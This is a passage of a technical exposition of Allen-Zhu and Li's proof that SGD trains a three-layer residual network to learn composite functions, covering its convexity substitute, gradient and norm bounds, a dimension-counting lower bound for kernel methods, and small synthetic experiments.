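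These bounds hold because Allen-Zhu and Li set the norm limits to ten times the bounds on the reference weights. The factor of 10 lets the trained increments move further from the start than the reference weights, which the second half of the proof requires. The bounds are loose. For a linear function, $C_s$ is 20,000 if $C^* = 10^4$, while the root mean square of $h$ is 2.5.

The matrix $V^*$ comes from the same construction, applied to $\alpha G$ instead of $F$. The factor $\alpha$ multiplies the weights directly, which is why $\tau_v$ is proportional to $\alpha$. Let

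$$\tilde\alpha = \frac{\alpha}{k\,(p_F C_s(F) + p_G C_s(G))}.$$

For a wide enough network, the reference weights then achieve

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A D_1^{(0)}W^*\tilde x - F(x)\|^2 \le \tilde\alpha^4, \qquad \|A D_2^{(0)}V^*z - \alpha\,G(\mathrm{out}_1(x))\| \le \tilde\alpha^2\,\|z\| .$$

The bound for $V^*$ holds for every input $x$ and every first-layer increment $W$, so one fixed matrix $V^*$ must work for any output that the first layer might produce during training. The proof again uses a net over $z$. A small change in $z$ can switch a neuron and make its contribution jump, but the coupling lemma's count shows that only a small fraction of the neurons switch between neighbouring grid points, so the total changes very little.

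The bottleneck makes this step much simpler than in the plain three-layer network, where each second-layer neuron receives a random mixture of all the first-layer neurons. Allen-Zhu and colleagues first have to show that this mixture contains a random multiple of the desired inner function, plus terms that behave like noise, and then apply the indicator step again. Their norm bounds therefore involve the complexity of the composed function. In the residual network, the norm of $W^*$ depends only on the complexity of $F$, and the norm of $V^*$ only on that of $\alpha G$. The number of training examples is proportional to $\tau_w^2$, so this separation keeps the complexity of $G(F(x))$ out of the sample size.

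### The reference weights under the trained pattern

So far, $W^*$ represents $F$ only with the initial activation pattern. The trained network uses the pattern $D_1$. Replacing one by the other changes the contribution of $W^*$ by

$$A\,(D_1 - D_1^{(0)})\,W^*\tilde x ,$$

which again involves only the neurons that flipped. The bound for vectors with few non-zero entries limits its length to about $\|W^*\|_F\sqrt{s/m}$. In the example with $m = 10^{12}$, $\|W^*\|_F$ is at most 1, so the change is at most about 0.05. The matrix $W^*$ depends on $A$, but this causes no problem, because the bound holds for all such vectors at once.

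In a wide enough network, the change is smaller than the error that $W^*$ already had, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A D_1 W^*\tilde x - F(x)\|^2 \le O(\tilde\alpha^4).$$

The same argument for the second layer gives

$$\|A D_2 V^* z - \alpha\,G(\mathrm{out}_1(x))\| \le \Big(\tilde\alpha^2 + O\big(\tau_v(\tau_v/\sigma_v)^{1/3}\big)\Big)\,\|z\| .$$

Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved an earlier version of this result for plain three-layer networks. They call good networks "plentiful" because there is one near every point on the training path.

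For the first layer, one more approximation follows. The initial weights contribute almost nothing, so the trained increment $W$ produces nearly all of the first layer's output: $A D_1 W\tilde x \approx \mathrm{out}_1(x)$. Subtracting this from the approximation for $W^*$ gives

$$A D_1\,(W^* - W)\,\tilde x \;\approx\; F(x) - \mathrm{out}_1(x),$$

with a mean squared error of at most $O(\tilde\alpha^4)$. If the first layer currently outputs 0.5 for an input with $F(x) = 0.6$, moving the increment from $W$ to $W^*$ with the pattern held fixed raises the output by about 0.1. A tenth of that move raises it by about 0.01.

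## The three-layer proof, second half: gradient bounds and distance to the reference

Near the random start, the reference weights represent the target well whatever the current increments are. Allen-Zhu and Li use this to bound the network's error by tracking the distance between the trained weights and the reference. The calculation is standard for convex losses, and most of the effort goes into finding a substitute for convexity.

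### The calculation for a convex loss

Let $L_t$ be the loss on the example drawn at step $t$, and let $g_t$ be its gradient at the current weights $w_t$. Start at $w_0=0$ and take steps $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta g_t$. For any fixed vector $w^*$, expanding the square gives

$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2=\|w_t-w^*\|^2-2\eta\langle g_t,\,w_t-w^*\rangle+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

A convex function lies above its tangents, so

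$$\langle g_t,\,w_t-w^*\rangle\;\ge\;L_t(w_t)-L_t(w^*).$$

Insert this into the expansion and add up all $T$ steps. Each intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain, and dropping the last one leaves

$$\frac1T\sum_{t<T}L_t(w_t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t<T}L_t(w^*)+\frac{\|w^*\|^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta}{2T}\sum_{t<T}\|g_t\|^2 .$$

If $w^*$ and all the gradients have length at most 1, then 10,000 steps of size $\eta=0.01$ bring the average loss to within $0.005+0.005=0.01$ of the reference's loss. The bound holds for every $w^*$ at once, so the algorithm does not need $w^*$ as an input. The number of weights does not appear in the bound, which is why the method suits very wide networks.

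### What replaces convexity

The proof above uses convexity only in the inequality for $\langle g_t, w_t-w^*\rangle$, so the network needs a substitute for that one inequality.

A very small change to the weights leaves the activation patterns $D_1$ and $D_2$ as they are. If the increments change in the directions $W'$ and $V'$, the output therefore changes at the rate $f(W')+g(V')$, where

$$f(W')=A D_1W'\tilde x+J\,A D_1W'\tilde x,\qquad g(V')=A D_2V'z .$$

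The $k\times k$ matrix $J$ is the slope of the second layer, meaning how strongly that layer's output responds to its input. It is given by $Ju=A D_2(V^{(0)}+V)(u,0)$. The first-layer change $W'$ affects the output once through the skip connection and once through the second layer, which is why $f$ has two terms. For the squared loss $\tfrac12\|y-\mathrm{out}\|^2$, the chain rule then gives

$$\langle\nabla L,\,(W-W^*,\,V-V^*)\rangle=\langle\, y-\mathrm{out},\; f(W^*-W)+g(V^*-V)\,\rangle .$$

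The first half of the proof supplies approximations for both terms on the right. It showed that $A D_1(W^*-W)\tilde x\approx F(x)-\mathrm{out}_1$, so

$$f(W^*-W)\approx F(x)-\mathrm{out}_1+J\,(F(x)-\mathrm{out}_1).$$

It also showed that $A D_2V^*z\approx\alpha G(\mathrm{out}_1)$, and that the initial weights $V^{(0)}$ contribute almost nothing. The trained increment $V$ therefore produces nearly all of the second layer's output, which is $\mathrm{out}-\mathrm{out}_1$. This gives

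$$g(V^*-V)\approx\alpha G(\mathrm{out}_1)-(\mathrm{out}-\mathrm{out}_1).$$

In the sum, $\mathrm{out}_1$ cancels. Replacing $\alpha G(\mathrm{out}_1)$ by $\alpha G(F(x))$, and collecting everything that does not fit into one error term, leads to

$$f(W^*-W)+g(V^*-V)=H(x)-\mathrm{out}+\mathrm{Err}.$$

Suppose first that the labels are exact, so $y=H(x)$, and write $e=H(x)-\mathrm{out}$ for the network's error. Then

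$$\langle e,\,e+\mathrm{Err}\rangle\;\ge\;\|e\|^2-\|e\|\,\|\mathrm{Err}\|\;\ge\;\tfrac12\|e\|^2-\tfrac12\|\mathrm{Err}\|^2 .$$

This inequality takes the place of convexity in the proof. If $\|e\|=0.1$ and $\|\mathrm{Err}\|=0.01$, the inner product is at least $0.01-0.001=0.009$, so a small enough step reduces the distance to the reference. Once $\|e\|$ falls below $\|\mathrm{Err}\|$, the inner product can be negative, and steps may lead away from the reference. Label errors add a multiple of $\|H(x)-y\|^2$ to the right-hand side, which becomes the $O(\mathrm{OPT})$ term in the theorem.

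The proof uses the reference weights $W^*$ and $V^*$ only to measure the direction of the gradient at the current weights, with the current activation patterns. It never evaluates the network at the reference weights, so the loss does not need to be well behaved between the current weights and the reference.

The proof also does not replace the network with its linear approximation at the initial weights. For this network, that would make the second layer nearly useless, because the untrained first layer outputs almost nothing and the linearised second layer would receive roughly $(0,1)$ for every input. At the current weights, the second layer receives the trained output $\mathrm{out}_1$, which contains information about $F(x)$. Vodrahalli's (2019) reading-group notes, *What can ResNets Learn Efficiently?*, make a related point, describing the nonconvex interaction terms as negligible "without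 linearizing". However, these terms are negligible only down to a certain size, which is given by the error term.

### The three parts of the error term

Written out, the error term is

$$\mathrm{Err}=J\,(F(x)-\mathrm{out}_1)\;+\;\alpha\big(G(\mathrm{out}_1)-G(F(x))\big)\;+\;\rho .$$

The remainder $\rho$ contains the approximation errors of $W^*$ and $V^*$ and the small contribution of the initial weights. Widening the network makes the first layer's share of $\rho$ as small as needed. The second layer's share is at most of order $\tau_v^2$ if that layer's initial weights are large enough, with $\sigma_v\ge1/\tau_v^2$.

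The other two parts exist because the first layer's output is not exactly $F(x)$. Moving $W$ towards $W^*$ corrects $\mathrm{out}_1$, but the correction also passes through the second layer and changes its output by $J(F(x)-\mathrm{out}_1)$, where the slope $J$ has spectral norm $O(\tau_v)$. The remaining part comes from the reference $V^*$, which applies $G$ to $\mathrm{out}_1$ instead of to $F(x)$. Its length is at most $\alpha$ times the Lipschitz constant of $G$ (the largest factor by which $G$ can magnify a change in its input) times $\|F(x)-\mathrm{out}_1\|$. The product of $\alpha$ and the Lipschitz constant is also $O(\tau_v)$.

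It remains to bound the first layer's error. The full output differs from $\mathrm{out}_1$ by the second layer's contribution, which is of order $\tau_v$, and the full target differs from $F(x)$ by $\alpha G(F(x))$, which is of the same order or smaller. Therefore

$$\|F(x)-\mathrm{out}_1\|\;\le\;O\big(\|H(x)-\mathrm{out}\|+\tau_v\big).$$

Multiplying by $\tau_v$ gives the bound on the whole error term:

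$$\|\mathrm{Err}\|\;\le\;O\big(\tau_v\,\|H(x)-\mathrm{out}\|+\tau_v^2\big).$$

Since $\tau_v$ is small, the part proportional to the network's own error is only a small fraction of $\|e\|$, and the term $\tfrac12\|e\|^2$ absorbs it. The part $\tau_v^2$ remains even when the network's output is perfect. Its square, $\tau_v^4$, gives the term $\alpha^4K^4$ in the theorem, because $\tau_v$ is $\alpha K$ up to logarithms. With $\tau_v=0.1$, and ignoring constants, $\|\mathrm{Err}\|$ is about 0.01 and its square about 0.0001.

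The true error term can be smaller, because the proof bounds its parts separately and they can cancel. Take the earlier one-dimensional example with $\alpha=0.1$, $G(z)=z^2$, $F(x)=0.6$ and $\mathrm{out}_1=0.65$, and suppose that the second layer already computes $0.1z^2$ exactly. Its slope at 0.65 is 0.13. The two parts are then

$$0.13\cdot(0.6-0.65)=-0.0065,\qquad 0.1\cdot(0.65^2-0.6^2)=0.00625,$$

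and they add up to only $-0.00025$. In general, a second layer with the correct slope would leave an error of order $\alpha^3$ instead of $\alpha^2$. The proof cannot use this, because it controls only the size of $V$, and a small $V$ can still have the wrong slope.

### Gradient bounds and step sizes

The expansion of the squared distance also contains the squared length of the gradient, which the proof has to keep small compared with the squared error. The gradient for each layer is the product of a column vector and a row vector:

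$$\nabla_V L=-D_2A^\top(y-\mathrm{out})\,z^\top,\qquad \nabla_W L=-D_1A^\top(I+J)^\top(y-\mathrm{out})\,\tilde x^\top .$$

The Frobenius norm of such a matrix is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For $V$, the row vector $z=(\mathrm{out}_1,1)$ has length at most $O(\tau_w+1)$, and $A$ has spectral norm $O(1)$. For $W$, the row vector $\tilde x$ has length $\sqrt2$, so the only uncertain factor is the slope $J$. Allen-Zhu and Li bound $J$ by multiplying the spectral norms of the matrices in it. The matrix $V^{(0)}$ has spectral norm $O(\sigma_v)$, and $V$ is smaller, which leads to

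$$\|\nabla_W L\|_F\le\|y-\mathrm{out}\|\cdot O(\sigma_v+1),\qquad \|\nabla_V L\|_F\le\|y-\mathrm{out}\|\cdot O(\tau_w+1).$$

Both gradients shrink in proportion to the error. For exact labels, the gradient terms in the expansion are therefore at most

$$\frac{\eta_w}2\|\nabla_W L\|_F^2+\frac{\eta_v}2\|\nabla_V L\|_F^2\;\le\;O\big(\eta_w(\sigma_v+1)^2+\eta_v(\tau_w+1)^2\big)\,\|e\|^2 .$$

If the coefficient of $\|e\|^2$ is at most $\tfrac14$, the term $\tfrac12\|e\|^2$ from the inner product is large enough to offset them. This requires $\eta_w$ to be below a small multiple of $1/(\sigma_v+1)^2$ and $\eta_v$ to be below a small multiple of $1/(\tau_w+1)^2$.

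The theorem's step size for $V$ is well within its limit. With $\tau_w=10$, $\tau_v=0.1$ and $\eta_w=0.01$, the step size is $\eta_v=10^{-6}$, while the limit is about 0.008 before constant factors are included.

The theorem sets the step size $\eta_w$ for $W$ at order $\delta$, independent of $\sigma_v$, although $\sigma_v$ has to be large to make the remainder $\rho$ small. With $\sigma_v=100$ and $\delta=0.01$, the stated gradient bound would require $\eta_w$ to be below about 0.0001, a hundred times smaller than $\delta$. Since $\sigma_v$ may also grow with the width, the stated bound cannot justify the theorem's step size for all permitted values of $\sigma_v$.

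The coupling lemma closes this gap. Multiplying separate spectral norms ignores the cancellation between the random signs in $A$ and the large entries of $V^{(0)}$. The lemma bounds the product directly:

$$\|A D_2V^{(0)}\|_2\;\le\;\tilde O\big(\tau_v(\tau_v/\sigma_v)^{1/3}\big).$$

For $\tau_v=0.1$ and $\sigma_v=100$, this is about 0.01, compared with about 100 from the separate norms. The slope $J$ then has norm $O(\tau_v)$, as in the bound on $\mathrm{Err}$, and the factor $\sigma_v+1$ in the gradient bound becomes $O(1)$. It is then enough for $\eta_w$ to be at most a small constant, which the theorem's choice satisfies.

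### Two step sizes and one distance

Because the two layers have different step sizes, the quantity that the proof tracks is a weighted distance:

$$\Phi_t=\frac{\|W_t-W^*\|_F^2}{2\eta_w}+\frac{\|V_t-V^*\|_F^2}{2\eta_v}.$$

Combining the substitute for convexity with the gradient bounds gives, for exact labels,

$$\tfrac14\|e_t\|^2\;\le\;\Phi_t-\Phi_{t+1}+\tfrac12\|\mathrm{Err}_t\|^2 .$$

Here $e_t$ and $\mathrm{Err}_t$ belong to the example drawn at step $t$. Summing over all steps and dividing by $T$ yields

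$$\frac1T\sum_{t<T}\|e_t\|^2\;\le\;\frac{4\,\Phi_0}{T}+\frac2T\sum_{t<T}\|\mathrm{Err}_t\|^2 .$$

The increments start at zero, so $\Phi_0$ depends only on the norms of the reference weights.

The step sizes satisfy $\eta_v/\eta_w=(\tau_v/\tau_w)^2$, up to logarithms. With this choice, $\tau_w^2/\eta_w=\tau_v^2/\eta_v$, so increments $W$ and $V$ at their respective norm limits contribute equally to $\Phi$. If the step sizes were equal, a bound on $\Phi$ that just keeps $\|W\|_F$ below 10 would also allow the second layer's $\|V\|_F$ to reach about 10, a hundred times its limit of 0.1.

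The ratio can also be understood by rescaling $V$ as $V=(\tau_v/\tau_w)\hat V$, so that $\hat V$ has the same limit as $W$. Gradient descent on $W$ and $\hat V$ with the single step size $\eta_w$ changes $V$ exactly as a step size of $\eta_w(\tau_v/\tau_w)^2$ on $V$ would. One factor of $\tau_v/\tau_w$ comes from the chain rule, and the other comes from converting $\hat V$ back to $V$.

### Keeping the weights within their limits

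Everything so far assumes $\|W_t\|_F\le\tau_w$ and $\|V_t\|_F\le\tau_v$, since the coupling lemma holds only under these bounds. The algorithm has no weight penalty or projection step to enforce them, so the proof has to show that plain SGD keeps the weights within them.

Adding up the step lengths gives too weak a bound on how far $W$ moves. If $\tau_w=10$, $\delta=0.01$ and $T=\tau_w^2/\delta^2$, there are $10^6$ steps. At a population risk of 0.01, the error on a typical example is about 0.1, so with $\eta_w=0.01$ each step moves $W$ by about 0.001. If all the steps went in the same direction, $W$ would move a distance of 1,000. Du and colleagues could add up step lengths because the errors on their fixed training set shrink geometrically. Here the error is only guaranteed to fall to order $\delta$, so the steps need not shrink to zero.

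The summed inequality gives a much better bound, because it also limits the final distance. Dropping the errors $\|e_t\|^2$ instead of $\Phi_{T_0}$ shows that after $T_0$ steps

$$\Phi_{T_0}\;\le\;\Phi_0+\tfrac12\sum_{t<T_0}\|\mathrm{Err}_t\|^2 .$$

The sum on the right is random, since it depends on which examples SGD happens to draw. Its average behaviour is under control, because each term has an expected value of at most order $\delta$, once the small part proportional to the network's error has been absorbed. To bound the deviation from the average, Allen-Zhu and Li use a martingale inequality. Given all earlier examples, the difference between a term and its expected value has mean zero, and $\|\mathrm{Err}_t\|$ never exceeds $O(\tau_w)$, so the differences largely cancel over many steps. Rescaling by the norm limits gives, with high probability,

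$$\frac{\|W_{T_0}\|_F^2}{\tau_w^2}+\frac{\|V_{T_0}\|_F^2}{\tau_v^2}\;\le\;0.08+O\!\left(\frac{\eta_wT_0\,\delta}{\tau_w^2}\right)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\eta_w\sqrt{T_0}}{\tau_w}\right).$$

The 0.08 comes from the two reference weights, whose norms are at most a tenth of the limits, so each contributes $4\cdot(1/10)^2=0.04$. The next term is the steady drift that $\mathrm{Err}$ can cause, and the last is the random fluctuation. If the right-hand side is at most 1, both increments are within their limits.

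With the numbers above, and ignoring constants, the drift and the fluctuation each come to exactly 1 at the end of training, which is slightly too much. The theorem leaves room for constants and logarithms in the step size, and a step size of $\eta_w=0.001$ solves the problem. Both terms are then 0.1 and the total is 0.28, so $\|W\|_F$ is at most $\sqrt{0.28}\cdot10\approx5.3$. The smaller step does not spoil the accuracy. The initial distance is

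$$\Phi_0\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\cdot0.001}+\frac{1}{2\cdot0.001}=1000,$$

because $\|W^*\|_F\le1$ and the term for $V^*$ has the same bound. The contribution of $\Phi_0$ to the average squared error is $4\cdot1000/10^6=0.004$, below the target of 0.01.

The fluctuation term also explains why the number of examples grows like $1/\delta^2$. For the error bound alone, a constant step size and about $\tau_w^2/\delta=10{,}000$ examples would do. In general, accuracy requires $\eta_wT\ge\tau_w^2/\delta$, and the fluctuation limit requires $\eta_w\sqrt T\le\tau_w$. Dividing one condition by the other gives

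$$\sqrt T\ge\frac{\tau_w}{\delta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad T\ge\frac{\tau_w^2}{\delta^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\eta_w\le\frac{\tau_w}{\sqrt T}\le\delta .$$

These are the theorem's values, up to logarithms. A sharper bound on the fluctuation might therefore reduce the number of examples.

The drift term grows with the number of steps, so the guarantee covers only a training run of the prescribed length, unlike the guarantee of Du and colleagues. In the example with $\eta_w=0.001$, ten times as many steps would raise the drift to 1, and the proof would no longer show that the weights stay in the region.

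The norm bound and the coupling lemma rely on each other, but an induction over training steps again keeps the argument from being circular. At step 0 both increments are zero. If the limits hold at all steps before $T_0$, the summed inequality is valid up to that point and shows that they also hold at $T_0$.

The lemma also has to apply to each new example. It does, because it covers any input chosen independently of the initial weights, and SGD draws every example that way. For one input, the lemma fails with probability $e^{-c\log^2m}$, where $c$ is a large constant. Even with $c=1$, this is about $e^{-3000}$ at width $m=10^{24}$, so the risk of failure remains negligible over a million examples.

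### From fresh examples to population risk

The error $e_t$ in the sum is the network's error on the example $x_t$, which SGD drew after computing the weights $W_t$ and $V_t$. So $x_t$ is a test example for these weights, and the expected value of $\|e_t\|^2$ is the network's mean squared error on the whole distribution. Taking expectations on both sides of the summed inequality therefore gives the theorem's bound on the average population risk. Frei and colleagues also had to bound the gap between training and test error, using Rademacher complexity, but that step is unnecessary here.

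*Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (2019) uses the same technique for classification with two-layer networks. Its version of SGD also draws a new example at each step. The difference between the population risk and the loss on the drawn example, summed over the steps, is a martingale. A Bernstein inequality bounds this sum using both how much the terms typically vary and how large they can get. For a fixed margin, the required width grows only like the square of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error. The very large widths in the three-layer theorem therefore come from other parts of the proof, mainly the worst-case count of flipped neurons.

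In practice, training usually makes many passes over the same data. From the second pass on, the weights already depend on each example, so an example's loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of the population risk. Allen-Zhu and Li remark that similar results hold for several passes over a fixed training set, but do not prove it. A proof needs some additional argument, because repeated passes can do harm even when the loss is convex. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) constructs a convex problem in which some weights minimise the training loss but have a high population loss, and part of the loss function steers SGD towards them. SGD still minimises the population loss during the first pass, but later passes can take it to the bad solution. This worst-case construction does not show that the three-layer network would overfit.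 A proof for several passes could use the norm limits to bound the Rademacher complexity of the networks that SGD can reach.

The guarantee bounds the average risk of the $T$ networks produced during training. To get a single network from it, one can pick a step at random. If the average risk is 0.01, at most a tenth of the steps can have a risk above 0.1, so the chosen network has a risk of at most 0.1 with a probability of at least 90%. In a convex problem, one could instead average the weights, since the loss at the average is at most the average loss. This can fail for the three-layer network, because averaging its weights can change the activation patterns and combine first-layer weights from one step with second-layer weights from another.

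### Where the weights end up

As in the toy case with two weights, $W_t$ need not approach $W^*$, and the proof does not even show that it ends closer to $W^*$ than it started. In the worked example, $W$ starts at a distance of at most 1 from $W^*$, but the bound at the end of training allows $\|W\|_F$ to be 5.3, which would put $W$ at least 4.3 away. The proof uses $W^*$ to keep the weights in the region where the coupling lemma holds, and many other matrices could do this equally well.

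The distance calculation tracks only the combined error, so the proof does not establish an order in which the network learns the two signals. Vodrahalli describes training as repeated rounds in which the network learns $F$, then $G(F)$, and then returns to both with less interference between them. This is plausible, but the calculation would be equally valid if the layers learned in some other way.

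The reference must fit the current activation patterns, which also helps explain why SGD can miss good weights with small norms. The weights that Allen-Zhu and Li constructed for products of six coordinates have a Frobenius norm of about $9.7\sqrt d$, and increasing the norm to $13.8\sqrt d$ reduces the error to 0.011. For $d=40$, these norms are about 61 and 87. In their experiments, SGD found no weights with both a comparable norm and a small training error, even when they also searched over penalties on weight size.

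The distance calculation does not apply to these constructed weights; if it did, SGD would have to succeed. The weights fit the target with their own activation pattern, but under the pattern of a randomly initialised network they need not represent it, so the gradient need not point towards them. Weights built from random neurons, as in the first half of the proof, would work with the current pattern. But the bound on their norm would be of order $d^3$, because the target is $d^3$ times a product of six coordinates. For $d=40$, that is 64,000 before constants.

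## The three-layer network against kernel methods: lower bound and experiments

The three-layer theorem gives a number of examples that is enough for the residual network to learn. To show that the network has an advantage, Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that kernel methods need many more examples for some of the same targets. They prove this by counting dimensions, without assuming anything about how the kernel method is trained. The two bounds show an advantage for the network only when the input has very many coordinates, but their experiments found an advantage with just 30.

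### Targets with hidden coordinates

Rescale the inputs so that each of the first $d_1$ coordinates is $+1$ or $-1$, decided by independent fair coin flips. The other $d-d_1$ coordinates may follow any distribution, as long as they are independent of the first $d_1$. Now pick $k\ge2$ of the first $d_1$ coordinates, with indices $i_1,\dots,i_k$. The base signal $F$ outputs these $k$ coordinates, and every output of $G$ is their product. Output $r$ of the target is therefore

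$$H_r(x) = x_{i_r} + \alpha\,x_{i_1}x_{i_2}\cdots x_{i_k}.$$

The learner does not know which coordinates matter, and there are $\binom{d_1}{k}$ possible sets. With about $k^2d/\alpha^8$ examples, the residual network's squared error is at most of order $\alpha^4$ times a factor exponential in $k$.

Suppose the kernels and the $N$ training inputs are fixed, with $N \le \binom{d_1}{k}/1000$. Then for at least 99% of the possible sets, every kernel predictor of the form $\sum_n w_nK(x,x_n)$ has a squared error above $\alpha^2/16$. Better training or a different penalty cannot help, because the bound holds for all weights $w_n$. A predictor that learns $F$ perfectly and ignores the composite signal has an error of $\alpha^2$ per output, so the kernel method has at best learned part of the composite signal.

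With $d_1=1000$ and $k=10$, there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ possible sets, and the bound applies up to $2.6\times10^{20}$ examples.

### Counting degrees of freedom

The proof needs only one output and the case $d_1=d$. For a set $S$ of coordinates, let $\chi_S(x)=\prod_{j\in S}x_j$, which is called a parity function. Under coin-flip inputs, the product of two different parity functions averages to zero, so they behave like perpendicular vectors of length 1. Every function of $x$ is a combination $f=\sum_S\lambda_S\chi_S$, and its squared error on the target $x_i+\alpha\chi_S$ is

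$$(\lambda_{\{i\}}-1)^2+(\lambda_S-\alpha)^2+\sum_{S'\ne S,\{i\}}\lambda_{S'}^2 .$$

If this is at most $\alpha^2/16$, then $\lambda_S$ is at least $\tfrac34\alpha$, and the squared coefficients of all the other size-$k$ sets add up to at most $\alpha^2/16$. An accurate predictor must therefore have a large coefficient on the right set $S$ and small coefficients on the other size-$k$ sets.

Suppose the kernel method can do this for $R$ different sets, with different weights for each. Write the coefficients of each successful predictor on these $R$ sets as a row of an $R\times R$ matrix, and divide each row by its diagonal entry. The matrix is then $I+E$, where $E$ has zeros on its diagonal and the squared entries in each of its rows add up to at most

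$$\frac{\alpha^2/16}{(3\alpha/4)^2}=\frac19 .$$

The squared Frobenius norm of $E$ is thus at most $R/9$, so $E$ shortens every nonzero vector in some subspace of dimension at least $\tfrac89R$. The matrix $I+E$ maps none of these vectors to zero, which means its rank is at least $\tfrac89R$.

But each row comes from a weighted sum of the same $N$ functions $K(\cdot,x_n)$, so the rank is at most $N$ and hence $R\le\tfrac98N$. With $N=\binom{d}{k}/1000$, the kernel method can succeed on only about 0.11% of the sets, well below the 1% that the theorem allows.

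A short general version of this argument, which Hsu (2025) gives in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, uses an average over targets. Among $M$ perpendicular functions of length 1, an $N$-dimensional subspace leaves an average squared error of at least $1-N/M$. Applied to the composite signal, this gives an average error of at least

$$\alpha^2\left(1-\frac{N}{\binom{d}{k}}\right)$$

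per output. At the theorem's limit on $N$, that is $0.999\,\alpha^2$, so on average the kernel method learns almost nothing about the composite signal.

Choosing the training inputs does not help a kernel method either, as long as it chooses them before seeing any labels. It can help other methods a great deal. For example, a method can learn a single parity function without noise from $d+1$ examples by asking for the labels of one input and the $d$ inputs that differ from it in one coordinate. The label changes exactly when the flipped coordinate belongs to $S$. Hsu points out that efficient methods of this kind exist even when some labels are wrong.

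### Fixed features and running time

The same proof works for linear regression on fixed features. Let $\phi$ map each input to $D$ numbers, and let the learner fit any linear function of them. If $D\le\binom{d_1}{k}/1000$, the squared error again exceeds $\alpha^2/16$ for at least 99% of the targets, however many training examples there are. One example is a network that trains only its output weights, where $D$ is the network's width.

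This result serves to compare running times. It does not replace the kernel bound, because a kernel may correspond to infinitely many features. Fitting $D$ weights takes at least $D$ operations, while the residual network's running time is at most $d^c$ for some constant $c$. Allen-Zhu and Li choose $k\ge4c$, which makes the required number of features larger than $d^{2c}$, so linear regression takes more than the square of the network's running time.

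For these targets, $\tau_w$ grows like $\sqrt d$, and the worst-case count of flipped neurons requires a width of order $\tau_w^8$, or $d^4$. Each training step handles about $d$ weights per neuron, and there are at least $d$ steps, so the constant $c$ is at least about 6 and $k$ is at least 24. The result also assumes that $d$ is at least of order $2^k$, which is about 17 million for $k=24$.

### Learners that the bounds do not cover

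Both bounds apply to methods that fix their features before seeing the labels. In *Backward Feature Correction*, Allen-Zhu and Li observe that using a kernel method twice can match the three-layer theorem. The first use learns an approximation $F'(x)$ with error of order $\alpha$. The second receives both $x$ and $F'(x)$, and learns a function of the form $F(x)+\alpha G(F'(x))$. The remaining squared error is of order $\alpha^4$, the same as for the residual network. Neither the two-step kernel method nor the residual network is guaranteed to learn $F(x)$ itself to within order $\alpha^2$.

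The targets that are hard for kernels are easy for a simpler method, which picks the coordinate most correlated with each output. When all the coordinates are coin flips, output $r$ has correlation close to 1 with $x_{i_r}$ and zero with every other coordinate. For $d=1000$, $k=10$ and $\alpha=0.1$, this method needs about 100 examples to find all the hidden coordinates, while the network's guarantee requires about $10^{13}$, ignoring constants. So the lower bound shows a weakness of kernels, but it does not show that the network learns these targets efficiently.

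This shortcut exists because the hidden coordinates can be read from the labels. In the three-layer theorem, $F(x)$ is both the intermediate result and part of the label, so there cannot be more intermediate features than outputs. With one output there is only one such feature, and Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that the separation from kernels then disappears. For a fixed number of outputs, the separation is between two polynomials in $d$, not between polynomial and exponential growth.

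### How large the input has to be

Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate the separation with $\alpha=d^{-0.1}$. They give the network's squared error as $\alpha^{3.9}$, using about $d/\alpha^8=d^{1.8}$ examples. For this error to be smaller than the kernel bound,

$$\alpha^{3.9}<\frac{\alpha^2}{16}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha^{1.9}<\frac1{16}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha<0.232,$$

so $d$ must exceed $0.232^{-10}$, or about 2.2 million. At that size the network uses about $2.6\times10^{11}$ examples. For $k=3$, the kernel bound applies up to about $1.7\times10^{15}$ examples, so the network has an advantage. For $k=2$, it applies only up to $2.4\times10^9$, which is fewer than the network needs. The two sample sizes cross only when $d$ reaches about $3\times10^{16}$.

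Much of this comes from the factors of 16 and 1,000 in the kernel bound, which the averaged bound does not contain. If we use the averaged bound and still ignore the constants in the network's guarantee, the crossover for $k=2$ falls to a few hundred coordinates.

But those constants matter far more, because $\alpha^{3.9}$ stands for $\alpha^4$ multiplied by constants and logarithms. Absorbing even a factor of 2 requires $\alpha^{0.1}\le\tfrac12$. With $\alpha=d^{-0.1}$, this means $d\ge2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The proved separation is therefore asymptotic and cannot explain an advantage at any practical size.

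### Experiments with 30 binary inputs

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the comparison on a small synthetic problem. The inputs have 30 random coordinates equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and the labels have 15 outputs. The base signal consists of products of pairs,

$$F(x)=(x_1x_2,\;x_3x_4,\;\dots,\;x_{29}x_{30}),$$

and the composite signal in output $i$ is $(-1)^i\alpha$ times the product of the first four pairs, with $\alpha=0.3$. A predictor that learns $F$ and nothing else has a squared error of $15\cdot0.3^2=1.35$, so a test error below 1.35 means that a method has learned some of the composite signal.

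The experiments compared the three-layer residual network with plain networks of two and three layers and with two kernel methods, the neural tangent kernel and the kernel that corresponds to training only a network's last layer. Networks were trained on 500 examples when all layers were trained and on 1,000 when only the hidden layers were. Widths ranged from 20 to the largest that fitted into 16 GB of GPU memory. The reported result for each method is the best test result from a search over learning rates and penalties on weight size.

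In both versions of the experiment, only the residual network learned any of the composite signal. The kernel methods performed much worse even at large widths.

The dimension count explains why the kernels failed. There are 5,852,925 sets of eight coordinates out of 30, and the kernels tested here treat all coordinates alike. On average over the random draws, a kernel method with 1,000 examples can therefore reduce the error from the composite signal by at most 0.02%. No such bound applies to the plain networks, so their failure is more informative. It suggests that the skip connection helped, although the plain networks might have succeeded with a different training method.

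Learning the composite signal is much easier for a network that has already learned the 15 pairs. The signal is then a product of four of 15 numbers, which leaves 1,365 possibilities instead of almost six million.

To test how much the base signal matters, Allen-Zhu and Li multiplied it by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and kept $\alpha$ at 0.3. The residual network learned the composite signal when $\beta$ was larger than about $\alpha$, but learning it became practically impossible when $\beta$ was smaller. This supports the idea that the network uses the stronger, simpler signal to find the pairs.

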